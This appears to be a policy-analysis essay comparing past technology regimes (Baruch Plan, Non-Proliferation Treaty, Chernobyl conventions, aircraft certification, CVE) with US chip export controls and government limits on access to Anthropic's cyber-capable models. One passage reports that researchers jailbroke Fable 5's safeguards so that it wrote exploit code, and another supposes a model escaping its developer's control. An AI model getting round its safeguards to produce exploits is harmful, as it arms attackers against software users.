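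A weapons ban can work for years without the strongest military powers, as long as its members do not expect to fight one of them. The best-known success is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But between December 2025 and February 2026, five members that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) left because they wanted mines for their own defence.

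The International Criminal Court survived active American opposition. After it opened in 2002, Washington asked governments to promise never to hand over Americans to it and threatened many of them with the loss of military aid. About 100 signed. Judith Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, compared governments that signed with those that refused, and found that refusal was more likely where the rule of law was strong and the government valued the court. Most of America's allies in Western Europe refused. American law exempted NATO members from the aid cuts, so they risked less by refusing than poorer states outside the alliance did. Allies were therefore freer to refuse than many non-allied states, although one would expect the reverse if security dependence decided everything.

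The importance of US participation also depends on the task. Every mine that a treaty member destroys makes some field safer, even if other states keep theirs. A common method for testing AI models could likewise be useful to the states that adopt it, even if the United States preferred another. But a ban on training dangerous models would leave out most of the companies able to train them if the United States did not join.

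## Earlier technology regimes: nuclear energy, aircraft and software flaws

Histories of older technology regimes show how governments reached their agreements, which counts of treaties and signatures leave out. They record who paid, whose draft became the text, and what allies and rivals did when the United States faltered. Nuclear weapons are the closest match for dangerous AI capabilities, the Chernobyl accident for incident response, and aircraft certification for evaluation standards. The public catalogue of software flaws, which the United States funds for everyone, comes closest to what Kindleberger expected of a generous leader.

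### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and the only plants that could make more. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes how a State Department committee under Dean Acheson recommended giving them up to an international authority. The committee's consultants, led by David Lilienthal and guided by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier who negotiated for the United States, added enforcement to the proposal.

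*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), presented to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would control uranium and thorium, own or manage every plant that could contribute to a bomb, and license and inspect all other nuclear work. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives. Inspection would be easier because any dangerous plant that the Authority did not run would be an obvious violation. But the Authority's plants would stand in many countries, and Baruch warned that a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months. He therefore argued that punishment had to be quick and that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

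Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge only once the controls and penalties were working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Soviet Union would have had to accept a survey of its resources at the first stage, while the United States disclosed nothing comparable. Washington could then have abandoned the plan and kept the information. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, secrecy about its uranium and about its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

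Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order by banning nuclear weapons first and introducing controls later. He also refused any change to the veto. Papers from Stalin's archive, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the Soviet position later shifted slightly. The Americans were criticising it for ignoring inspection, so in November Stalin approved a call for inspection bodies within the Security Council system. At the end of December, the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

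The United States won the support of almost every country on the commission but achieved nothing, because nuclear control was a weakest-link problem and the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most, had refused. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet Union's alternative to an agreement was its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949, and Washington had no peaceful way to make that alternative much less attractive.

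The United States could also do well without an agreement. Many officials thought the nuclear monopoly gave them diplomatic power, and the government relied on the bomb to balance Soviet troops in Europe. The Department of Energy concludes that American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the plan as a whole. This fits the bargaining models, in which a leader that does well alone has little reason to accept terms it dislikes.

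Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure, and they doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet government like a grave threat. The dispute over the veto may have been unnecessary. Wallace and other critics noted that if a country broke the treaty, the other members could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided.

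### What two rivals could agree on

By 1968, five states had nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Alberque (2017), the two governments worked closely together on the articles about the spread of weapons. The treaty required much less of them than the Baruch Plan would have.

| | Baruch Plan (1946) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
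|---|---|---|
| What states with the bomb give up | All their bombs, once the controls work | No bombs, though they promise to negotiate on disarmament |
| What other states give up | National control of any work that could lead to a bomb | Nuclear weapons, but not civilian nuclear power |
| Who must accept inspection | Every member | Members without nuclear weapons |
| What happens to violators | Rapid punishment, with no veto | No fixed penalty; the Security Council can act, subject to the veto |

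The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to address a smaller problem than the one the United States had failed to solve when it alone had nuclear weapons, and they left most of the burden to other countries. Neither had to open its weapons plants to the other, so they avoided the conflict between transparency and security that had blocked the Baruch Plan.

The relative power of the United States and the Soviet Union had also changed. In the forum that Maddux introduced, Nuti writes that the United States at first shared some of its nuclear weapons with its NATO allies because it cared more about strengthening the alliance than about limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, it wanted fewer governments to be able to start a nuclear war. If Nuti is right, the United States wanted a common rule more as its superiority shrank, the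 opposite of what the simple form of hegemonic stability theory predicts.

Although they were rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union became good at working together. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* recounts that senior officials from both countries shared sensitive intelligence about proliferation and regarded one another as genuine partners. States without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion".

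Allies also had reason to complain. An American document in the National Security Archive records German resentment that Washington had sought Soviet agreement on a draft before consulting NATO. It also mentions a report that the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, wanted a time limit of perhaps 15 years. The final treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its wording left NATO's nuclear arrangements in place. The allies could thus adjust a bargain that the superpowers had written. India, which belonged to neither alliance, refused to sign, and France and China stayed out until 1992.

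### A suppliers' club with a reluctant leader

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium made in a reactor from Canada with heavy water from the United States. A committee of exporters had already listed equipment that should go only to buyers who accepted inspection, but the list did not cover technology, and France, a major exporter, was not on the committee.

The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how the United States organised a new group of nuclear exporters. Kissinger, then secretary of state, did not want his country "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He argued that a new nuclear state would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so they should take some of the responsibility. A leading state reasons this way when it no longer thinks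 it gains enough to act alone. Kissinger still expected to end up "in a leading position", and he chose a quiet meeting of the main exporters over a large public conference.

Kissinger decided to approach the Soviet Union and France first. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France, and France did not want to join what looked like a cartel of nuclear "haves". The United States had some leverage because it sold France enriched uranium, but Kissinger won the French over by promising that the group would decide only by consensus. The seven founders (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) agreed on guidelines in 1975.

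The other suppliers accepted a weaker text to secure France's membership. Canada wanted exporters to insist on full-scope safeguards, which meant inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear plants, not just the imported ones. France objected, and the United States stayed out of the argument to avoid isolating France. The final guidelines required inspection of listed exports and called for restraint in selling sensitive technology, but they were not legally binding. France was much weaker than the United States, but it obtained real concessions because it could undercut the whole arrangement.

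The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next. Exporters kept using the guidelines, and Washington pressed individual governments to block particular sales, for instance to Pakistan. The group met again only after the Gulf War, when Western governments discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. It then adopted a requirement for full-scope safeguards. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from this requirement, even though India's nuclear test had prompted the group's founding. It now has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

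Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the success of such controls depends on the number of great powers. Exporters compete for customers, so buyers can use rival offers to get technology on looser terms. Great powers try to stop this, and are most likely to succeed when there is only one of them and least likely when there are several. With two, the result depends on how intense their rivalry is. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014.

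The theory can explain what happened in 1946, because the United States had the only bombs but was not the only great power. However, there are few cases, and the states that most wanted the bomb may have built it first. Gheorghe expects more proliferation as more great powers compete.

China is the main rival in AI, as the Soviet Union was in nuclear technology in the 1970s. It is also a key supplier, as France was then, and its open-weight models would undercut any restriction that American companies accepted. A suppliers' group for dangerous AI capabilities would therefore need China's consent, and would probably have to offer something like the consensus rule to get it. It would also require governments to bind private companies, whereas in the first decades of nuclear technology governments funded and controlled the work themselves.

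A state that is sure it could strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from building more bombs, so the superpowers could stop competing at some point. Zaidi and Dafoe mention as another obstacle that nobody has identified a similar point for AI. The superpowers could also agree to freeze the number of nuclear states while keeping their own arsenals. The equivalent for AI would be an American and Chinese agreement to keep the strongest models out of other hands, but it would do nothing about the danger from those two countries' own models.

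### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government warned no other country. Two days later, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a short statement.

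Governments then moved fast. Their experts met at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in July and drafted two conventions in about four weeks. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion. The first came into force in October 1986 and the second in February 1987.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when radioactive material may cross a border in quantities that matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then supply information that helps them protect their people, such as the likely cause, what the reactor is releasing and which way the weather will carry it. Every member names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own open around the clock.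 The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report those voluntarily.

Under the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, any member can ask others for help, even if the accident began elsewhere. A member that receives a request must reply promptly, but it may refuse. The requesting country directs the work on its own territory and repays the costs if the helper requires it.

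No dominant state wrote or funded these conventions alone. The leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies called for a convention on 5 May, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a warning system on 14 May. The United States did not ratify either convention until September 1988, almost two years after the first entered into force. But it paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and the agency had grown out of an American proposal of 1953. The case supports Keohane's view that states can build on an institution without relying on the leader that helped to found it.

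The conventions were also easy for governments to accept. They did not require any country to close a reactor or admit inspectors, and the Soviet government had an interest in looking open after hiding the accident. Much of the drafting was already done, because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on exchanging information in 1985. Few governments had paid attention to these guidelines before the accident.

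Because the duties are so light, a state can ignore them with few consequences. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any of its plants was the source, and the convention gave other members no way to check. The levels were too low to harm anyone in Europe, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

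An AI incident would be harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear accident. Radiation from Chernobyl set off an alarm in Sweden without Moscow's cooperation, but a model that escaped its developer's control or helped with an attack might leave nothing that a foreign government could recognise. A company would probably be the first to know, and it would have its own reasons to stay quiet. A warning could also help others repeat an attack if it included details of how the model carried it out. Warning other countries about a reactor accident does not carry that risk.

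### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's certificates that an aircraft is safe, as long as the certificates meet agreed minimum standards. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of the checking, so for American aircraft the rest of the world relied heavily on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). American taxpayers and companies paid for the work, and other governments benefited for little more than the cost of reviewing it. American companies also gained, because one set of tests let them sell their aircraft worldwide.

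That arrangement depended on trust in the FAA. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty reading from a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The FAA had let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification and had not fully understood how powerful the software was.

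| Regulator | Grounded the aircraft | Cleared it to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and most of the world followed within two days. On 12 March, the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. It changed its position on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights. This was the first major case in which the American regulator followed others.

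China's motives are uncertain. Its airlines flew about a quarter of all 737 MAX aircraft, so it had a strong safety reason to act, but it was also in a trade dispute with Washington and was developing a competing airliner. The behaviour of America's allies is better evidence that the FAA had lost authority, because they had no comparable dispute with Washington. Europe does, however, have Boeing's competitor Airbus. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and review parts of the aircraft that Boeing had not changed. When it cleared the plane, it added conditions the FAA had not imposed, including temporary limits on using the autopilot for some high-precision landings.

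Regulators kept cooperating after the FAA, which had led the regime, failed and lost their trust, but cooperation became slower. The FAA invited nine other aviation authorities, including China's, to join a review of how it had certified the aircraft. It still does the main work on American planes, but other regulators now check more of it. This costs more, and regulators reach different decisions at different times, as the gap of more than a year between the American and Chinese decisions showed.

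Europe could step in because it already had an agency whose engineers certified Airbus aircraft. Countries without such an agency mostly had to choose whose judgement to follow. Britain has some of this capacity for AI in its AI Security Institute, but few other governments could repeat an American evaluation of a frontier model.

AI evaluation also lacks several things that made the aircraft regime work. Regulators had agreed on minimum standards decades before the crashes, and independent investigators could use flight recorders to establish what had gone wrong. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, but developers replace AI models within months, so a second government might not finish checking a model before it was out of date.

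### The catalogue of software flaws

Before 1999, security companies each used their own names for software flaws, so a customer could not easily tell whether two warnings concerned the same problem. That year MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, started a common list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The list gives each flaw a number, a short description and links to further information. Software companies, governments and security teams around the world now use these numbers to match a warning to the right repair.

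The United States government pays for the core of the system through a contract with MITRE. More than 400 organisations in about 40 countries, including Chinese companies such as Huawei, assign numbers themselves, mostly for flaws in their own products. Anyone can use the list for free. On most of the five signs in the first section, the United States is a leader that pays here, since it bears the cost, keeps the system open to everyone and has attracted even its rival's companies.

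China uses the catalogue but also runs two national databases. Since September 2021 it has required companies to report new flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. This gives the Chinese state early knowledge of flaws in software that foreigners also use. A rival can therefore use a public good while building a system that serves its own security services.

On 15 April 2025, MITRE told the catalogue's board that its funding would run out the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American agency responsible for the contract, extended it by 11 months just before it expired. CISA later said the problem was contract administration, not a shortage of money. Still, a service that much of the world depended on had come within hours of losing its main source of support, and other governments had no say in the decision.

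Substitutes appeared quickly after the scare. Several board members announced a CVE Foundation, which they wanted to take over the programme so that it would no longer depend on one government. A public computer-security team in Luxembourg presented a decentralised numbering system, and in May 2025 the European Union opened the European Vulnerability Database. The foundation and the numbering system had been in preparation before the scare, and a European law of 2022 had already required the database.

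None of the alternatives has replaced the American CVE catalogue. The European database gives flaws its own numbers but links them to CVE numbers, and it takes much of its information from the American catalogue. The catalogue has kept running past the end of the extension in March 2026, still mainly on American money. Other governments could easily afford to share the cost, so their continued dependence looks like the waiting game in the public-goods models, in which each state prefers that someone else pay. It also reflects the value of a single list, because security teams would face the confusion of the 1990s again if Europe, China and the United States each used separate numbers.

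A catalogue of flaws in AI models would be harder to run in the same way. A software flaw is usually a specific mistake that the maker can repair, and its catalogue number helps people find the repair. If a user can get a model to help with an attack, there may be no single mistake to describe, and a fix for one version of the request may not stop the next. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot make users install a safer version. Publishing the weakness would then help attackers while giving defenders few ways to respond.

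### Crises and leaders

Most of these regimes changed after a shock. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, that this is the usual pattern. They see little prospect of binding AI rules while the United States and China both put national advantage first. A serious AI crisis could change that by making the dangers of inaction too obvious for governments to ignore.

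From three case studies, they conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to agreement when the problem is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers about equally, people trust the experts, and suitable institutions already exist. The financial crisis of 2007–08 met all these conditions. Banks failed in every major economy, and the G20 and an existing forum of regulators gave governments somewhere to negotiate stricter rules.

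The other two cases went less well. In May 2017, the WannaCry software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock their files. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. The COVID-19 pandemic was far deadlier, yet governments argued about where it came from and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues regard it as a warning that even a global catastrophe may produce no lasting system.

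The nuclear record supports parts of this argument. India's test led to the suppliers' group, and the discovery of Iraq's programme revived it after 12 years without meetings. States adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl, helped by an existing agency and ready-made guidelines. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was as great a shock as any technology has caused, but no agreement on control followed. The conditions help to explain why, since no agency existed and the bomb had strengthened one major power rather than harming all of them.

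Chernobyl does not fit one of the conditions, however. The harm was very unequal and one superpower was clearly to blame, but agreement came faster than in any of the paper's three cases. A more likely explanation for the speed is that the commitment was small. A duty to warn requires little of governments, so they will accept one within months of a disaster, whereas Baruch's plan would have required them to give up control of a whole industry. An AI crisis might therefore lead quickly to an incident channel without making limits on dangerous models achievable.

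The evidence also has a selection problem. Historians remember the crises that led to treaties, but crises after which governments did nothing are harder to count. Two of the paper's three cases are disappointments, which reduces the problem. However, Wilkinson and colleagues did not compare crises with and without a dominant state, so they cannot show that crises matter more than dominant states do.

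In several cases, a crisis gave a powerful state the opportunity to act. Without Kissinger's approach to Paris, India's nuclear test might have led only to more meetings of the old committee. After the financial crisis, the rich economies dominated the bodies that wrote the new rules, and poorer countries hurt by the collapse had little influence. By contrast, the leading state was itself at fault in the 737 MAX crashes, so some of its authority passed to other regulators.

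Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments draft AI agreements now, so that they are ready for a crisis. This would favour whoever writes the drafts, since governments in a hurry tend to start from an existing text. The United States has the most experience with frontier models and could write them, but in 1986 governments started from the IAEA's guidelines. A draft from an international body would give non-allied states more say in the rules before an emergency left them little time to object.

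## Dangerous AI capabilities: who gets access, and who decides

The United States can keep dangerous AI capabilities from other countries by restricting either the chips needed to train a strong model or access to the finished model. It has restricted chips since 2022. In June 2026 it ordered a company to deny foreigners access to two models, and the order applied to allies as much as to China.

### Chips: Washington moves first

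On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It had consulted its main allies but acted before they agreed to do the same. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why this was risky. American companies dominated several kinds of chip-making machine, and the regulations listed 11 that had no foreign substitute. China would probably have needed decades to replace these machines on its own, but with Dutch or Japanese help it might have needed only a year or two. Dutch and Japanese companies also made over 99% of the world's lithography scanners and steppers, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon.

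Washington therefore wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their companies from filling the gap and to block sales of their most advanced lithography machines. Both agreed in January 2023 and kept the terms quiet, probably to avoid Chinese retaliation. The United States had moved first, as Kindleberger would expect of a leader, and CSIS says it did so partly to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

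Japan and the Netherlands also had some bargaining power, because the American policy would have failed without them. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) reported that Japan drew up its own controls and said it was not aligning itself with the American measures. Dutch and Japanese companies could also keep servicing machines already in Chinese factories, while American toolmakers had to stop. France had won softer terms from the nuclear suppliers in the 1970s because their policy, too, would have failed without it.

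American pressure continued, however. In 2023 the United States unilaterally restricted sales of some older ASML machines, and in September 2024 the Dutch government aligned its licensing rules with the American restrictions. The Dutch trade minister said the decision was "for our safety". China's commerce ministry blamed it on American coercion meant to serve "global hegemony", according to Asia Financial's *China Slates US After Dutch Bow to ASML Chip Curbs Pressure*.

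Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to remove the remaining differences. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes its clause against servicing as critical. If negotiations failed, the United States would extend its own rules to foreign machines that depend on American technology. ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, and its finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14–15%. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the Dutch government called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable" in November 2026, when the bill was still before Congress. If it passed, the Dutch government could either adopt the American rule or have the United States enforce it anyway,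 which is the position Gruber described.

Meanwhile, the United States was selling more chips to China. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, eased the licensing of some chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional figures in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

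A security argument for treating chips and lithography machines differently is that a chip wears out or becomes obsolete, while a machine can keep producing new chips for years. But treating them differently also means that Nvidia gains sales in China while ASML may lose them. In 2022 American companies shared the cost of the controls, so the case for seeing the United States as a generous leader was stronger then than it is now.

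### Ranking other countries

The chip controls soon reached countries that were neither rivals nor makers of chip machinery, because Chinese companies could buy or rent chips there. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could import advanced chips freely. Countries under arms embargoes, including China, could expect to be refused. Most other countries needed licences, which the United States would normally grant until a country's imports reached a fixed limit.

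The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) also set conditions for companies from the United States and favoured countries that wanted a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the favoured group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it, so a company with 100,000 chips could have put at most 7,000 in Malaysia. American companies also had to keep half of their chips in the United States.

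The ranking did not follow alliances closely. The favoured group included neutral Ireland but not Poland, a NATO member. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. In the meantime, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress estimates such remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

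The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass them on to China. The table compares it with the rule it replaced.

| Destination | Rule of January 2025 (never enforced) | Position since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
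| Favoured allies, such as Japan | No licence needed | No licence needed, unless the chips serve large Chinese customers |
| The five newly listed countries | Licence, normally granted up to a national allocation | Licence, decided case by case; companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report |
| United Arab Emirates | Same as the five countries | Licence, unless only preapproved companies take part |
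| China | Licence, normally refused | Case-by-case licences for some chips, and new limits on renting abroad |

The limits on renting apply worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Foreign data centres must also find out who owns and controls their customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, but now appears to claim authority over services that foreign companies provide.

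The exemption for American companies gives them a commercial advantage that has less to do with security. An American cloud company can import chips for a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. One defence of the exemption is that Washington can investigate and punish an American company more easily. Still, Malaysian companies face the delay and uncertainty of licensing, and may lose customers to American companies as a result.

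Licence decisions will also depend partly on how well a country enforces its own export controls and how far it cooperates with American authorities, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The Commerce Department could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, and can add more countries to the list. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

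Singapore and Malaysia, the two governments with the most to lose, complied within days. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country did not enforce other countries' export controls but could help American officials carry out checks there. Singapore also asked for "trusted access" for legitimate users. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reported that Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply while he sought clarification. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, so it could hardly risk losing its supply of chips. This leverage is what Farrell and Newman called the chokepoint effect. The American inspections and customer checks also give Washington information, which they called the panopticon effect.

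Alliance with the United States again did not guarantee better treatment. Thailand is a treaty ally, yet it is on the new list. The United Arab Emirates is not a treaty ally, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had moved it into a favoured export group in July, and it still faced a new licence requirement four months later. Israeli chip designers also lost out, because they cannot qualify as "authorized" designers under the new rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Governments that depend on American chips have to plan for changes that close ties with Washington may not prevent.

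### Mythos Preview and the wait in Europe

The first dispute over access to a finished model began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that would use the model for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. All 11 are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

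Access was a club good, but much of what the members produced was public. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Once the maintainers had repaired it, users everywhere, including in China, could install the fix. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The members' advantage was mostly that they knew about flaws before they were repaired, while outsiders running the same software did not.

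Britain's AI Security Institute got early access to test Mythos, but the rest of Europe had to wait. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems used by European banks and utilities. The Next Web reported that no European institution could see the findings. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to be given access to the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to meet members of the parliament, citing short notice.

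OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the European Commission access to its own new model. According to the privacy association IAPP, a Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed. Anthropic offered ENISA access after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, but the two sides then had to agree on security arrangements. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites a Financial Times report that one issue was how much Anthropic could see of EU systems when European bodies used the model. European caution therefore caused some of the delay, in addition to Anthropic's choice of partners.

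Access was widening by then. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, across more than 15 countries. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards, so defenders had limited time to prepare.

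### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Fable 5, with strict safeguards, was for the general public, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, the company received a government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

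*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the June order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. The January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted companies from favoured countries and any model weaker than the best open-weight one. The June order made no exception for allies.

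The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had used the method to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

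Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with transparent rules and technical evidence.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting Fable 5 back on sale, and most of the public evidence comes from its own account. But its first objection is specific enough to be persuasive. Every model the company later tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could produce the same exploit code. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), government testers also agreed that the model's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Officials may have had secret evidence of a greater danger, but they have not published any.

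On 26 June, after two weeks of negotiations, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders. The approval covered only a set of American organisations. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners.

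In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The company also promised American agencies earlier access to new models and their safeguards, computing power for research, and its threat reports before publication. It made no matching promise to allied governments. Washington therefore gained more information about dangerous models from the dispute, and it could decide how much of that information to share.

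### Containing a hazard or closing a club?

One reading is that the United States contained a danger on everyone's behalf. A model that helps attackers find flaws threatens every country with vulnerable software, and only the American government could stop an American company at a few hours' notice. The other reading is that the United States turned a shared defence into a club good by cutting off foreigners and then restoring American defenders' access first.

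Anthropic's restrictions in April fit the first reading well. Mythos Preview could do things that other public models could not, and limiting its use gave software makers time to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. People outside the programme also benefited from those repairs. The choice of members was less clearly in the common interest, since a European bank using the same software as an American bank had just as much to protect.

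The June order is harder to justify as containment. If foreigners could already get the same exploit from other models, blocking Fable 5 protected nobody from it. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger, because an American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign criminal, while a German hospital could use it for defence. Anthropic's October 2026 programme instead lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access based on their work. A government has reason to be more careful with foreigners, because it has less control over them than over its own citizens. But that does not explain why the order treated a British government tester like an anonymous user in a hostile country.

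The harm to foreign defenders was probably limited. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so partners abroad could presumably still use the older Mythos Preview. Americans also lost access to both new models for two weeks, because the company had difficulty checking nationality and not because the order required it. In practice, American organisations gained an advantage only on 26 June, when some of them regained access to Mythos 5 while foreign partners kept waiting.

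The way the decision was made supports the second reading more strongly. Britain's institute had early access to Fable 5 and helped test its safeguards before release, but this did not give Britain a say in who could use the model. British users lost access along with everyone else. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the press coverage of the order mentions any consultation with an allied government. The need for speed could excuse a failure to consult on 12 June, but not during the next two weeks, when Washington and Anthropic negotiated the terms on which foreigners could regain access.

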